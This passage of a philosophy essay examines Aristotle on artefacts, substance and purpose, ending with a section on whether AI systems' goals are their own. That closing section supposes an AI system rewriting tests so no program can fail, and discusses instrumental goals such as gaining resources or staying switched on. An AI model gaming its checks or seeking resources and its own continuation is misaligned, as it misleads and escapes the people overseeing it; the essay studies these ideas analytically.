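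### Organisms that are not substances

The usual arguments that artefacts are not substances assume that all living things are substances. Errol Katayama rejects this assumption in *Aristotle on Artifacts* (1999). He agrees with the standard view that artefacts are not substances, but argues that Aristotle's two tests for substance are eternity and actuality, and that some organisms fail them too.

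No individual horse lives for ever, so the eternity must belong to its form. Aristotle says in *On the Soul* II.4 that living things share in the everlasting by reproducing, except those that are incomplete or arise spontaneously.

Katayama's doctoral thesis, *The Substantial Status of Artifacts in Aristotle's "Metaphysics"* (1996), explains how the two tests fit together. He argues that living things differ from artefacts in that they can have an active power that realises itself. This power is present in the father, then in the movement of the semen, and then in the young animal's own growth, so it can pass from one generation to the next. He rejects the contrast that an artefact's form exists only potentially in the craftsman while a young animal's form exists actually in its parent, because the offspring's form is also only potential in the parent.

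A craft is not a power of this kind. Aristotle remarks in *Generation of Animals* that nothing passes from the carpenter into the timber. A finished bed therefore has no power to make another bed, and the form of the bed continues only if people keep making beds.

Mules also lack the power. In *On the Generation of Animals*, Aristotle says that infertility is only occasional among human beings, whereas "the whole of the mule kind is sterile". An infertile man still belongs to a kind whose form other people pass on, but a mule is the offspring of a horse and an ass, and no mules pass on its form. Aristotle also mentions animals in Syria that are called mules and do breed, which may be why Katayama excludes only *some* mules.

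Aristotle explains the sterility of mules by temperature. In his view, the horse already tends towards sterility, its generative secretion becomes colder when mixed with that of the ass, and the ass is nearly sterile even when it mates with its own kind. He thinks a cross between two such animals, which is also contrary to nature, must be sterile.

The other organisms Katayama excludes are those that arise spontaneously. Aristotle believed that oysters, for example, form in mud without parents. Such an oyster does not get its form from an earlier one or pass it on to a later one.

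Aristotle's treatment of other hybrids suggests that being fertile is not enough for a hybrid to have a form. He thought that dogs and foxes could interbreed and have fertile young, which some scholars take to mean that new species could arise. Connell (2022), in *Hybrids in Aristotle's Generation of Animals*, argues instead that hybrids have no form at all, because passing on a form requires two parents that already share it. After several generations, the descendants of a male dog and a vixen would look like foxes, but on her reading they would not have the form of a fox.

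Connell admits that this is perplexing, since these animals are alive and Aristotle holds that the soul of a living thing is its form. Katayama's argument does not depend on so strong a claim. A mule might have a form and still fail his test, because it has no power to pass that form on to another generation.

In *Metaphysics* VII.8, Aristotle discusses the mule as an exception to the rule that like produces like. He suggests that the horse and the ass share a nearest genus, which has no name but would be something like a mule. He is trying to bring the mule closer to the rule, and he does not say whether it is a substance.

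### What counts as artificial

If some organisms are not substances, we cannot identify artefacts just by asking which things are not substances. In *Aristotle on Artificial Products* (2024), Katayama asks what makes something artificial. He shows that a definition common among philosophers, on which an artefact is something made intentionally for a purpose, leaves many cases unclear. A college may lay a concrete path between two buildings, students may wear one across the grass without meaning to, and a herd of elephants may tread one through a forest. All three paths serve the same purpose. Beaver dams, sawdust, musical performances and states are also unclear cases.

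Katayama looks for Aristotle's answer in *Physics* II.1, which contrasts things that exist by nature with things that come "from craft" (*apo technēs*). The modern definition has its roots in that chapter, but in *Aristotle on Artificial Products* he doubts that it captures what Aristotle meant. For example, a path that students wear into the grass serves a purpose, but it is hard to name a craft that produced it.

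Katayama (2018), in *Aristotle's Physics II 1 and Cultivated Plants*, allows for things that are essentially natural but have artificial aspects. A cultivated plant owes some of its features to the grower's craft, yet it grows from its own inner source. Katayama therefore separates three questions about a thing: whether it is natural, whether it is alive and whether it is a substance.

### The price of each view

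Corkum has to use "substance" in a weaker sense, by which anything is a substance in a sufficiently narrow domain. He accepts this and replies that narrow domains are of little interest. But if we consider only piles and their properties, a pile of sand is a substance, because it has a slope and a height and we do not predicate it of anything else. Relative fundamentality does not explain on its own why a house is more unified than the pile, so Corkum still has to appeal to the house's form or characteristic activity.

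In *Neo-Aristotelian Metaphysics* (2025), Corkum notes that philosophers expect substances to bear properties, be individuals, be unified and be fundamental. Critics object that no single kind of thing can play all these roles. A chair is an individual that bears properties, but on Corkum's account its unity is accidental and it is only relatively fundamental. Whether we call it a substance depends on which roles we think matter most.

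Part of the disagreement with Papandreou's all-or-nothing view may therefore be about words. *Aristotle's ontology of artefacts* (2024), a review of her book for the *Bryn Mawr Classical Review*, asks what is at stake between that view and one on which substance comes in degrees, and why she does not consider fundamentality as a test. Papandreou and the reviewer can agree that a house has a form and ranks below a horse, but they disagree about why, since she points to the house's actual parts and he points to what grounds its form.

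Katayama can use "substance" in a strong sense, but he has to give up the simple contrast between organisms, which are substances, and artefacts, which are not. A mule, like a horse, eats, moves and heals its own wounds, and its organs keep it alive. Yet on his view neither a mule nor a bed is a substance. He can still say that the mule is natural and the bed is not, but he can no longer use that difference to decide what counts as a substance.

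Corkum objects that the argument from eternity assumes the sense of "separate" that he rejects. He adds that Aristotle might have thought people have always made tools and always will. This is plausible for tools in general, but less so for any particular kind, such as the vacuum cleaner. Katayama can also answer that even if there have always been beds, carpenters would have kept the form in existence, not a power in the beds.

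Aristotle never lists eternity among the marks of substance, which counts against Katayama. In VII.16 he removes the elements and the parts of animals from the list of substances because they are only potentialities. The test of eternity is also hard to use outside Aristotle's own biology. He believed that there had always been horses and always would be. If species evolve and die out, no organism has an everlasting form, and the horse fails the test, as the mule and the bed do.

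## Whether the purpose is the maker's, the user's or the tool's own

A ship's rudder is for steering, whether or not it is a substance. A carpenter made it and a helmsman uses it, so if its purpose comes from people, it could come from either. Plato and Aristotle both give the user more authority than the maker, at least about what a good tool is like.

### The flute player and the helmsman

In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates says that three arts concern any object, those of using it, making it and imitating it (601c–602a). Only the horseman knows what form a bit and reins should have. The painter who depicts them does not know, and neither do the workers in brass and leather who make them. Socrates says that the excellence of anything, living or not, depends on the use for which nature or a craftsman produced it. A flute player therefore finds out by playing which flutes are good, and tells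 the flute maker what to make. According to Plato, the player has knowledge, while the maker has only a correct belief, which he gets by listening to the player.

The flute player has authority here because she knows more, not because a good flute is whatever she wants it to be. She discovers which flutes play well and could be wrong about one. So Plato's argument leaves open whether the flute's purpose also comes from the user.

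Aristotle uses a similar example in *Physics* II.2 (194a33–b8), where he argues that anyone who studies nature must know both form and matter. The helmsman knows what form a rudder should have and gives the instructions, while the carpenter knows which wood to use and how to work it. The helmsman is in charge because the form depends on what steering requires. If the blade is too small, for example, the ship turns too slowly, and the helmsman notices first.

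Papandreou takes this to mean that the future user sets the end and the carpenter adopts it before starting work. The finished rudder, like a house, still depends on a user to maintain it and set it working each time. She thinks this is true even of a clock, although it needs very little help.

Not every user's purpose determines what a tool is for. In the *Topics*, Aristotle mentions the strigil, a curved scraper that Greeks used to clean sweat and dirt off their skin. Someone could scoop up water with a strigil, but a sensible user goes by the knowledge relevant to strigils.

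When the person who orders a tool and the person who later uses it want different things from it, Papandreou holds that the first person's purpose determines its function. Drinking from a strigil does not give it a second function, in her view, because the drinker's intention changes nothing in the metal. Aristotle also mentions a cheap device that smiths made to serve as both a roasting spit and a lampstand. This device does have two functions, because both guided its making. Papandreou adds that it still has only one form, a single structure that serves two ends, so having two functions does not make it a heap.

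Aristotle's remarks about shoes in *Politics* I.9 support her. We can wear a shoe or exchange it, but he says it did not come into being for exchange. On this view, users influence a tool's purpose before somebody makes it, but much less afterwards.

### Three modern theories

Modern philosophers also disagree about where an artefact's function comes from. Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, lists the designer's intentions, users' practices and goals, and a history of selection and use among the main answers. Another is the part an object plays in a larger system, as a rudder does in a ship.

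On the simplest theory, the designer's intention determines what a tool is for, so a rudder is for steering because its designer meant people to steer with it. But designers have many intentions, and not all of them matter. Houkes and Vermaas (2009), in *Produced to Use*, point out that a company may produce both mobile phones and laptops to increase its market share, but this does not put them in a single category of "market-share-enlargers".

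Houkes and Vermaas base their own theory on what they call a use plan, a series of considered actions that someone takes to reach a goal and that involves handling objects. For instance, putting water in the pot and ground coffee in the filter to make coffee is a use plan for the pot, the filter and the coffee. An object's function is the capacity that helps such a plan succeed.

A tool's function still depends on more than what its user wants. I am justified in saying that a rudder has the function of steering only if I believe, and can justify believing, that it can steer and that the plan for using it works partly for that reason. I must also have passed the plan on to others or learned it, directly or indirectly, from the person who designed it. For Houkes and Vermaas, designing consists mainly in working out a plan and communicating it, and a designer need not produce a new object.

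The history-based theory instead explains a tool's function by why people keep making tools of that kind. Carpenters copy earlier rudders because those rudders steered ships, so rudders are for steering. Ruth Millikan, among others, explains the functions of both tools and organs this way. The theory can explain why a rudder copied faithfully by a carpenter who doesn't understand it is still for steering. But it has trouble with the first rudder, which had no predecessors and was surely for steering too. Houkes and Vermaas argue that none of the existing versions of the theory accounts for some basic facts about how people design and use things.

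### A rudder on the wall

Suppose the owner of a seaside pub buys an old rudder and hangs it on the wall. Neither the designer's intention nor the history of rudders has changed, so theories that base purpose on either one imply that the rudder is still for steering. Houkes and Vermaas consider a similar case, a retired aeroplane on show in a museum. If we define artefacts by their use plans alone, the aeroplane has become a museum piece and the rudder an ornament.

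They add to this definition that an artefact must be something that somebody intentionally produced for a purpose. Otherwise, running water would be an artefact whenever we wash our hair with it, and so would the planet Jupiter when engineers use it to speed up a space probe. But the use plan still determines what *kind* of artefact it is, and the purpose in the plan can differ from the maker's. For example, the rudder in the pub is an artefact because a carpenter made it, and an ornament because the owner uses it as one.

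This seems wrong, or at least incomplete. If a fisherman buys the rudder from the pub and fits it to his boat, he puts a rudder back to use rather than turning an ornament into a rudder. The case therefore counts against the claim that the purpose belongs to the user, if "the user" means whoever has the tool now.

The purpose may still depend on more than the wood. Suppose the owner also orders an exact copy of the rudder from a carpenter, just to hang beside the first. The copy could steer a ship equally well, but nobody meant it to. According to the designer's theory, the two rudders have different purposes even though they are physically alike. Papandreou mentions a similar problem about a ship that can sail but was built only for exhibition. She suggests that metaphysicians can leave this problem to others, since they want to know what makes the planks one thing, and the answer is the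 same for this ship as for one built to sail.

### A broken rudder

A rudder whose blade has split from top to bottom cannot steer, but it is still for steering, which is why we call it broken and not just oddly shaped. The designer's theory explains this easily, since people often fail to get what they intended. So does the history-based theory, because the broken rudder still belongs to a kind that carpenters copied for the sake of steering.

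A theory based on use has more difficulty, because nobody can sensibly plan to steer with such a rudder. Houkes and Vermaas accept that a car wrecked beyond repair is no longer a car, only a twisted mass of steel and plastic. To explain malfunction, they distinguish between effective use, which follows a plan that is rational to carry out, and proper use, which follows a plan that society has endorsed, usually because recognised designers communicated it. Proper use is not always effective, so an object can malfunction.

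This explanation is reasonable, but it means that the individual user no longer sets the standard. For example, a broken rudder is still broken even if the helmsman is happy to drift.

Broken tools are also a problem for Aristotle. If a rudder that cannot steer is a rudder in name only, as his wooden saw is a saw in name only, then there is no longer a rudder to be broken. His remark that a cup without its handle is still a cup helps with a rudder that has lost a corner, but not with one that no longer works. He could say that what remains is potentially a rudder, since a carpenter could mend it, but this would not explain why it is defective, because a plank is also potentially a rudder and is not defective.

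### A screwdriver and a paint tin

Many people open paint tins with a screwdriver because the tip fits under the lid. None of the three theories requires us to conclude that screwdrivers are for opening paint tins. The designer intended them to turn screws, and people keep making them because they do. Houkes and Vermaas allow that a piece of steel and plastic can be a screwdriver in one plan and an opener in another, but add that we may reserve the name for the plan with a privileged place in society.

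A new use can become standard alongside the old one, as happened with aspirin. People took it for pain long before doctors began to recommend a low daily dose to prevent blood clots. Houkes and Vermaas say that whether the same tablet is a painkiller or a blood thinner depends on whether someone takes it under the plan for relieving pain or the plan for preventing clots.

Suppose a manufacturer intends its aspirin only for headaches, but a doctor tells a patient to take a tablet for his heart. On the designer's theory, the patient is using a painkiller for something it is not for. Papandreou's rule about the strigil leads to the same conclusion, since the new use did not change the tablet. This conclusion is hard to accept once the treatment is well established. On the history-based theory, aspirin can have the second function, but only after people have begun to produce it because it prevents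 clots.

A single user with a paint tin therefore cannot change what a tool is for, though many users with a tested practice perhaps can. This suggests that the helmsman's authority to instruct the carpenter is better understood as coming from his knowledge of steering than from owning the ship or happening to want a rudder. Any other competent helmsman would ask for much the same thing.

### Using something that has an end of its own

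A rudder may still have an end of its own even if its purpose comes from the people who steer and it exists for others to use. Aristotle's examples help to explain why.

In *Politics* I.4, Aristotle says that a helmsman has a lifeless tool, the rudder, and a living one, the lookout. He then treats the slave as a similar kind of living tool, and in the *Nicomachean Ethics* he explicitly calls the slave a living tool. There he adds that a master cannot be friends with a slave as a slave, but can be friends with him as a human being. So although Aristotle defends slavery, he admits that the slave is a human being, and he thinks human beings have an end of their own, which is to live well by using their reason.

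Aristotle also accepts, in *Politics* I.6, that war can enslave people who are not slaves by nature. If being used were enough to take away a person's end, a prisoner of war would lose his end when somebody bought him and regain it when he was freed. It is much more plausible that he has the same end throughout, and that slavery prevents him from achieving it.

Aristotle could not consistently deny that those he calls slaves by nature have a human end, though one might object that he does. He says that such a slave belongs entirely to his master and is like a separate part of the master's body, and the end of a part depends on the whole. But in I.13 he also says that slaves are human beings and share in reason, which is why he finds it puzzling whether they have virtues.

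A ridden horse is a less troubling example. The rider decides where it goes, but its organs still work for the horse. If winning a race leaves it lame, the race was a success for its owner but bad for the horse. Houkes and Vermaas remark that we might even be said to use a taxi driver to get from the airport to a hotel. The driver has a role in our plan but also plans of his own.

So the fact that people use a rudder does not show that it lacks an intrinsic purpose. To show that, we would need a fact about the rudder itself, such as that nothing in it works to preserve it, which may well be true. The examples do not show that the rudder has an intrinsic purpose either. We know that the horse has one because of how it lives, not because somebody rides it.

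### Between intrinsic and extrinsic

In *Instrumental Relations in Aristotle's Intrinsic Teleology*, a master's thesis at the University of Ottawa, Lauzon (2023) argues that a thing's end need not be either entirely its own or arbitrarily imposed on it by others. Lauzon is mainly replying to Monte Johnson, who holds that every function of an artefact is ultimately incidental. Johnson points out that we can prop a door open with a chair or scratch an ear with a pencil, and he thinks these functions explain as much about the objects as their supposedly essential ones do.

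Lauzon places two kinds of case between the extremes. The first, "quasi-intrinsic", is the way a living body uses its materials. The water in an eye is still water, and nothing in its nature directs it towards sight, but it is part of the eye rather than a separate tool like a pair of glasses. The second, "quasi-extrinsic", is the relation between a house and the people it shelters. They are separate things, but a house is related to human nature because of what it is, since people need shelter to live a full human life.

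Some of the evidence for the first category is weak. To distinguish a body's use of materials from a craftsman's use of tools, Lauzon relies on a passage in *On Breath*, a short work that most scholars believe Aristotle did not write. According to the passage, crafts use fire only as an instrument, while nature also uses it as a material. The example of the eye does not depend on this passage, because Aristotle says elsewhere that the inside of the eye consists of water.

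Lauzon also applies the first category to households and cities, where Aristotle gives each member a function, like an organ in a body. On this view, master and slave share the household's end. Johnson objects that a household does not have the unity of an organism, and that treating people as parts with functions threatens their standing as individuals. Lauzon replies that a community depends on its members keeping their own natures, just as the eye depends on water remaining water. This does little to answer the objection in the slave's case, because he can keep his human nature while the household stops him from living as a human being should.

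The second category matters more for artefacts. Lauzon argues that the ends of crafts depend on natural goods, not on anyone's wishes. Health is the end of medicine whatever a particular doctor wants, and doctors deliberate only about how to achieve it. Aristotle makes a related point about money in *Politics* I.9. Food is worth seeking because our nature requires it, but Midas could have starved however much gold he had. Lauzon concludes that someone who sets out to build an object with no definite shape or function has an intention but no real purpose, however carefully he works.

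This gives Lauzon a good answer to Johnson. A chair on wheels makes a poor doorstop, but that does not make it a faulty chair. It is faulty if it collapses when somebody sits on it. So holding a door open and seating people are not equally incidental functions of a chair.

Artefacts that serve no natural need are harder to account for. Lauzon says that the products of unnatural crafts have no essence and are like aggregates. But a roulette wheel has a definite structure, its parts work together, and it can malfunction just as a rudder can. It is hard to see why it should be less of a whole than a chair just because people can live well without gambling. The need a tool serves may explain why its purpose is good, but a tool can have a purpose without serving a natural need.

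Even for a house, the link with human nature is limited. On Lauzon's account, a house is for shelter regardless of what its builder or present owner wants. But the need for shelter belongs to people, not to the house itself.

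## Whether a made thing could have a purpose of its own

A house does not need shelter, but that does not rule out other made things having needs. To tell whether a made thing could have a purpose of its own, we have to separate how it came to exist from what governs its behaviour now.

Papandreou finds this distinction in Aristotle's *Physics* and applies it to ice as well as to the planted olive tree. Ice from a freezer melts just as ice on a pond does, so it has the same inner source of change.

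Papandreou's most striking example is theriac, an ancient drug mixed from dozens of hard-to-find ingredients. Theriac is so complicated that it would hardly ever come about by chance. But Aristotle holds that every portion of a true mixture is the same as the whole, and that such a material has its own powers, like melting or smelling sweet. She concludes that theriac is a natural thing, even if only art can produce it.

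Later commentators on *Physics* II.6 imagined a stone that falls and becomes smooth enough on the way down to serve as a seat. Papandreou thinks the stone really is a seat, although nobody made it.

We cannot tell whether a thing is natural just by asking whether somebody made it. Being natural also does not give a thing an end of its own. The drug theriac has natural powers, but only doctors and patients want a cure, and the drug is no worse off if it cures nobody.

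### Puppets and self-weaving shuttles

Aristotle knew of machines that seemed to move by themselves. In *On the Motion of Animals*, he compares animals to automatic puppets, in which one tiny movement releases the levers and sets off the rest. He also mentions a toy wagon that turns in a circle when a child drives it straight ahead, because its wheels are of different sizes. An animal's bones and tendons work in a similar way. Esposito (2025) points out in *Homo ex Machina* that Aristotle immediately limits the comparison, because animals have sensation and imagination and puppets do not.

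In *Generation of Animals* II.1, Aristotle uses the same machines to explain how a father can shape an embryo that he is no longer touching. The parts of a machine at rest have a sort of potential for motion. When something outside moves the first part, that part moves the next, and so on. In the same way, the semen carries on a movement that the father began.

Papandreou classes these machines as artefacts because their ability to move comes from their builders. This is a surprising reason for her to give, since it concerns the machines' origin rather than what governs them now. By the same reasoning, horses made by Plato's divine craftsman would be artefacts, yet she counts them as natural.

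She could say instead that a puppet moves only as wood and string, just as a bed falls only because it is heavy. But wood and string do not usually dance, and the puppet dances because of how its maker put it together. Something has to set it off, but Aristotle thinks that animals also need some earlier change to start moving. An inner source of movement therefore separates animals from beds much more clearly than from automata.

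In the *Politics* (I.4), Aristotle imagines that every tool could do its own work, either on command or by anticipating its master's wishes, like the legendary moving statues of Daedalus. If shuttles wove and lyres played by themselves, he says, master builders would not need servants and masters would not need slaves.

The self-weaving shuttle works without a weaver, but it still weaves what the master wants. So a tool does not get an end of its own just by working unaided, or even by figuring out what somebody wants. But the example does not prove that the shuttle lacks one, because a slave also carries out his master's wishes and still has a human end.

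Calling something a "machine" can also prejudge whether it could have a purpose of its own. Esposito distinguishes an older idea of machines, as extensions of human labour, from one he associates with Descartes, on which we can study a machine's structure without asking whom it serves. We cannot learn from a definition whether something we built might also do work for itself, though if we define a machine as a device for doing people's work, it may seem obvious that its purpose belongs to people.

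### Kant's watch

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant proposed a test based on what a thing's parts do for one another. In *The Critique of Judgement* (1790), he first imagines someone finding a regular hexagon drawn in the sand of a country that seems uninhabited. The finder would conclude that a rational being had drawn it, because wind, waves and animals would almost never produce such a figure. The hexagon is a purpose in Kant's sense, but only as a product of art.

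A tree is what Kant calls a natural purpose, which he provisionally describes as something both cause and effect of itself. A tree produces other trees of its kind. It also produces itself as it grows, by converting what it absorbs into its own material. And its parts keep one another alive, since the tree makes its leaves but repeatedly stripping them off kills it.

In section 65, Kant contrasts an organism with a watch. The wheels of a watch are there for one another's sake, because each helps to move the rest. But no wheel makes another wheel, and no watch makes another watch. A watch also cannot replace a missing part or repair itself. Kant says that a machine has only "moving power", whereas an organism also has "formative power", which it passes on to materials that lack it.

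Asking whether their parts make and maintain one another is a better test for Aristotle's puppets than asking whether they move by themselves. The puppets fail this test because their parts only pass on movement.

However, Kant also requires that no rational being outside the thing produced it according to a plan. A cell built in a laboratory would fail this requirement even if all its parts produced one another. Kant did not have to consider such a case, because he thought the parts of an artificial instrument could never produce one another. If they could, we would have to decide which of his two requirements matters more.

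Kant is also cautious about organisms themselves. He calls the concept of a natural purpose "regulative", meaning that it guides our investigations, as when an anatomist assumes that every part of an animal is for something. According to *The Inexplicability of Kant's Naturzweck*, he thinks we can never know that judgements about purpose in living things are true.

### Activity that maintains itself

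Some philosophers of biology now claim that organisms really do have purposes. On their "organisational" account, a system has ends of its own if its activity produces and maintains the parts that activity depends on. A heart, for example, pumps blood to the whole body, including its own muscle, so it continues to exist partly because of what it does. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* argues that this approach keeps Kant's commitment to both mechanism and purpose, but only by radically reinterpreting what he meant by a natural purpose.

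In *Organisms ≠ Machines*, the philosopher Daniel Nicholson (2013) uses the account to distinguish organisms from machines. A machine serves its maker or user, while an organism acts on its own behalf to maintain its organisation. Moss and Nicholson (2011) credit Aristotle with founding the study of living things on the idea of intrinsic purpose.

Nicholson borrows an example in which the pump in an air conditioner ultimately serves the owner, as a saw serves the carpenter, while an elephant's heart serves the elephant. Nicholson concludes that an elephant's parts have functions but the elephant itself does not.

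He also argues that an organism determines what its parts are like. Experiments in the 1940s produced newt embryos with extra sets of chromosomes, which had fewer but larger cells. In a normal embryo, three to five cells form the wall of a kidney duct, seen in cross-section. In embryos with five sets of chromosomes, one to three large cells stretched around a duct of the same size. This is good evidence that the whole affects its parts, but it does not by itself show that the newt has a purpose.

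One objection is that some machines behave as if they had ends. A thermostat keeps a room at a steady temperature, and a torpedo steers towards its target. In 1950, Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener, two pioneers in the study of feedback and control, argued that if a mechanical dog behaved like a living dog, we should say that both had the same kind of purpose.

Nicholson replies that very different processes can produce the same behaviour. In the eighteenth century, the engineer Jacques de Vaucanson exhibited a mechanical duck that swallowed grain and later excreted. After his death, people examined the duck and found that the excrement had been loaded into the tail beforehand rather than made from the grain.

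He adds that a torpedo still exists when we switch it off, whereas an organism cannot stop working without falling apart. This is a little too simple, because laboratories can freeze bacteria for years and then revive them. But the cold preserves them only by slowing their decay, and at ordinary temperatures they have to keep rebuilding themselves. A torpedo does not rebuild anything, even when it is running.

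Nicholson does not think that an artificial origin would prevent a thing from having a purpose of its own. If biologists built a cell from scratch and it then maintained and regenerated itself, he thinks it would act on its own behalf. He therefore keeps Kant's requirement about the parts but drops the one about origin.

### From a sand pile to a synthetic genome

The following table applies the test to five things. "Faring badly" means failing in a way that matters to the thing's own continued existence, with or without suffering. A thing's end survives the loss of every user if the thing itself could still fare well or badly once nobody wanted it for anything.

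| Thing | Does it make its own parts? | Can it fare well or badly? | Does its end survive the loss of every user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sand pile | No | No | It has no end to lose |
| House | No | Only as a shelter for somebody | No, although it could still give shelter |
| Robot cleaner that docks to recharge | No | Only as a cleaner for somebody | No, although it might go on cleaning for a while |
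| Bred dog | Yes | Yes | Yes, though any work people bred it for loses its point |
| Bacterium with a synthesised genome | Yes | Yes, since it can thrive or starve | Yes |

When the robot cleaner's battery runs low, it goes back to its dock, much as a hungry dog goes to its bowl. But the dog turns its food into muscle and blood, while the robot only recharges a battery that came from a factory and is slowly wearing out. The robot could also sit in a cupboard for two months without much harm, whereas a dog left unfed for that long would starve.

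The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built an earlier machine, the homeostat, to regain its balance after a disturbance. It could try 390,625 combinations one after another, but according to a remark Nicholson quotes, it did so only because Ashby wanted it to. A better reason for denying that the homeostat had an end of its own is that regaining its balance did nothing to produce or repair its parts. Ashby's wishes are a weaker reason, because a biologist might also want a cell to survive, and survival would still be the cell's own end.

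This reason would not apply to every possible robot. Suppose a robot cleaner made new brushes, motors and circuits for itself out of raw materials, and would soon break down if it stopped making them. By Nicholson's test, it would be much closer to having a purpose of its own, even if it still cleaned somebody's floor.

The dog, like the ridden horse, has its own end and also serves one that people chose. Nicholson says that people who domesticate animals "hijack" their activity for extra functions. Breeders have given bulldogs flat faces, which make it hard for many of them to breathe. Breeders want this face, but it is a defect by the dog's own standard. Many bulldogs also need surgery to give birth, so they would be unable to do so if every breeder disappeared. That would still be bad for the dogs, which shows that their end does not disappear with the breeders.

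Researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute in the United States reported the bacterium in 2010. They synthesised a copy of a natural genome and put it into a cell that no longer had its own. Nicholson denies that they created an organism, because the rest of the cell already existed. The bacterium is therefore a weaker test than a cell built from scratch. Still, people made the genome, and the cell used it to make its own proteins and to divide.

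People can also give bacteria tasks that are good for the manufacturer but not for the cell. Some companies use modified bacteria to produce human insulin. Making insulin takes energy and materials that the bacteria could use to grow, so cells that lose the added genes often outgrow the others unless the manufacturer prevents it.

### Natural selection as a maker

One could object that organisms also get their functions from outside. A dog's heart pumps blood because earlier animals with hearts that pumped well left more offspring. So natural selection seems to have given the heart its function, much as an engineer gives an air conditioner's pump its function. Perhaps the whole dog exists only to pass on its genes.

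Gambarotto and Mossio (2022) reply that there must already be purposive organisms struggling to survive before natural selection can favour some over others. In their view, selection gives a scientific account of extrinsic purpose but not of intrinsic purpose.

They are right that something has to stay alive before it can leave more offspring than its rivals. But an opponent could accept this and still say that the first living things stayed alive without having any purpose, and that purposes came later through selection.

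A better reply may be that natural selection is not a user. Unlike an engineer, who wants the pump to work, selection wants nothing and does not benefit from the heart. Later in the book, in the *Methodology of the Teleological Power of Judgment*, Kant says that a thing can be a means only for an organised being. Water and soil can be useful to a plant, but not to a mountain. If this is right, a dog can be a means for a shepherd but not for selection.

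The objection also relies on the theory that functions come only from a history of selection. Suppose a chemist assembled an exact copy of a bacterium, molecule by molecule. On this theory, the parts of the original would have functions and the parts of the copy would not. Yet the same poison would damage both cells in the same way, and it is hard to believe that only the original would have stopped working properly.

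Nicholson similarly complains that theories based on selection do not fit physiology, which is not directly concerned with history. The English physician William Harvey explained in 1628 how the heart drives blood around the body, more than two centuries before Darwin published his theory. Supporters of the historical theory can answer that Harvey knew the heart's function without knowing why it had that function. This is a fair answer, so the copied bacterium is the stronger case against their theory.

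Reproduction is harder for the organisational account to explain. Pacific salmon die soon after they spawn, so spawning does not help them maintain themselves. Nicholson says that parent and offspring are two instances of the same organisation, which maintains itself across generations. This answer is close to Aristotle's idea that living things share in the everlasting by reproducing. But it makes the "self" in self-maintenance much larger than a single fish, and brings the account closer to the view that organisms exist to continue their line.

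### How much self-maintenance is enough

No organism maintains itself without help. Human beings, for example, cannot make their own vitamin C. But even a candle flame helps to maintain itself, because its heat melts the wax that feeds it. If helping to maintain itself were enough to give a thing a purpose of its own, the flame would have one, and perhaps the robot cleaner would too.

Defenders of the organisational account can require a system to have different parts that produce and maintain one another. This excludes the flame, which did not make its wax or wick, and the robot, which did not make its battery. There will still be borderline cases, such as a machine that replaced half its parts, which might have an end of its own only to some degree. The distinction would still be useful, since a dog and a torpedo would differ greatly in this respect.

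Nicholson discusses borderline cases of another kind, such as insect colonies and films of bacteria. It is hard to say whether a colony has an intrinsic purpose or only its members do, and he points out that it is just as hard to say whether the colony is one individual or many. He takes this as a reason to think that having a purpose of its own is what makes something a single organism.

George (2025), in *An Aristotelian-Thomistic Discussion of the Definition of Life*, argues in the opposite direction, from an artefact's lack of unity to its lack of a purpose of its own. She agrees that a plant differs from a streetlamp that turns itself on, because the plant uses some of its energy to grow new parts. But she argues that even an artefact that made its own parts would not strictly move *itself*, since it would be a collection of substances and not a single thing. She agrees with the aggregate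 reading that whatever an artefact tends to do comes from the natural things in it.

Her argument assumes that artefacts are collections, which supporters of the other two readings dispute. The best reason for calling a vacuum cleaner a collection was that its motor and hose do not depend on it to be what they are. A machine that constantly remade its own parts would be different, because those parts would not exist without it.

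George could reply that a steel gear made by such a machine would still be a steel gear if we took it out. But some bacterial enzymes also keep working outside the cell, such as those that break down stains in washing powder. If a part that keeps its powers after removal must have been a separate thing all along, then the bacterium is a collection too. Papandreou argued that, for living cells, we should ask what a part is like inside the whole, not after we remove it. George could use this to defend the bacterium's unity, but she would then need a reason not to apply it to the gear.

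## Whether an AI system's goals are its own

Today's AI systems do not make or repair the parts they run on. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, consists of billions of numbers adjusted in training, and it runs on chips from a factory. Someone can switch it off, store the numbers for a year and start it again without loss. By the test of self-maintenance, it has no purpose of its own.

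Even so, engineers often describe AI systems as having goals, including some that nobody gave them. Several writers have used Aristotle's distinction between natural things and artefacts to ask whose goals these are, but they do not all mean the same thing by a system's "own" goal.

### Three senses of "its own goal"

Suppose a company asks an AI system to fix a program until it passes every test, and the system rewrites the tests so that no program can fail them. If we say that passing the tests has become the system's own goal, we could mean any of three things.

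We could call a goal the system's own if the system represents it internally. For example, something in the system might stand for the result "all tests passed" and steer what it does next. Even a thermostat has its own goal in this sense, because it contains a setting that controls the heating.

We could also mean that nobody intended the goal. The company wanted a program that worked, and the engineers who built the system did not want it to tamper with tests.

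Finally, we could mean that reaching the goal is good for the system itself, as taking in water is good for an oak.

A goal can be a thing's own in one of these senses but not in the others. The thermostat's owner chose its setting, and the thermostat is no better off in a warm room. The oak benefits from water even if nothing inside it represents water, and even if a gardener planted it for shade.

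A purpose can also be intrinsic to a system without being good for it. If Papandreou is right about tools, cutting is a saw's purpose because of what a saw is, even though it does the saw no good.

### Goals that nobody assigned

Researchers in AI safety worry about "instrumental goals", which are useful for reaching many other goals. Having more money or computing power, or staying switched on, would help with almost any task. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, explains such goals by treating AI systems as complex artefacts, whose ends people impose through design, training and use. Silicon conducts electricity by its own nature, but it doesn't naturally tend towards answering questions, just as wood doesn't naturally tend towards being a bed.

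An AI system can have several imposed ends at once. Chips are the matter of a computer, the computer is the matter of a trained model, and a company may build the model into a service. The end that guided the training may differ from the company's end, and both may differ from what a customer wants.

Fourie thinks unassigned goals can arise in two ways. One is through what Aristotle calls hypothetical necessity, where something is necessary *if* a certain end is to be reached. His example in *Physics* II.9 is that a saw must be made of iron if it is to do its work. Anyone who wants to cut wood needs a hard material, though nothing forces iron to become a saw. Similarly, suppose training rewards a system for planning far ahead, and the system then has to work where resources are scarce. Acquiring resources may become necessary for its end, although no designer asked for it.

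This explains why the end requires resources, but not why the system gets them. A saw needs iron, but a smith has to know this and fetch the iron. In an AI system, something produced by training must do the smith's part. Fourie says this may be the system's learned policy, its way of choosing what to do. But he treats "pursuing" a goal as only a description of how the system functions, so he leaves open whether it represents the goal internally.

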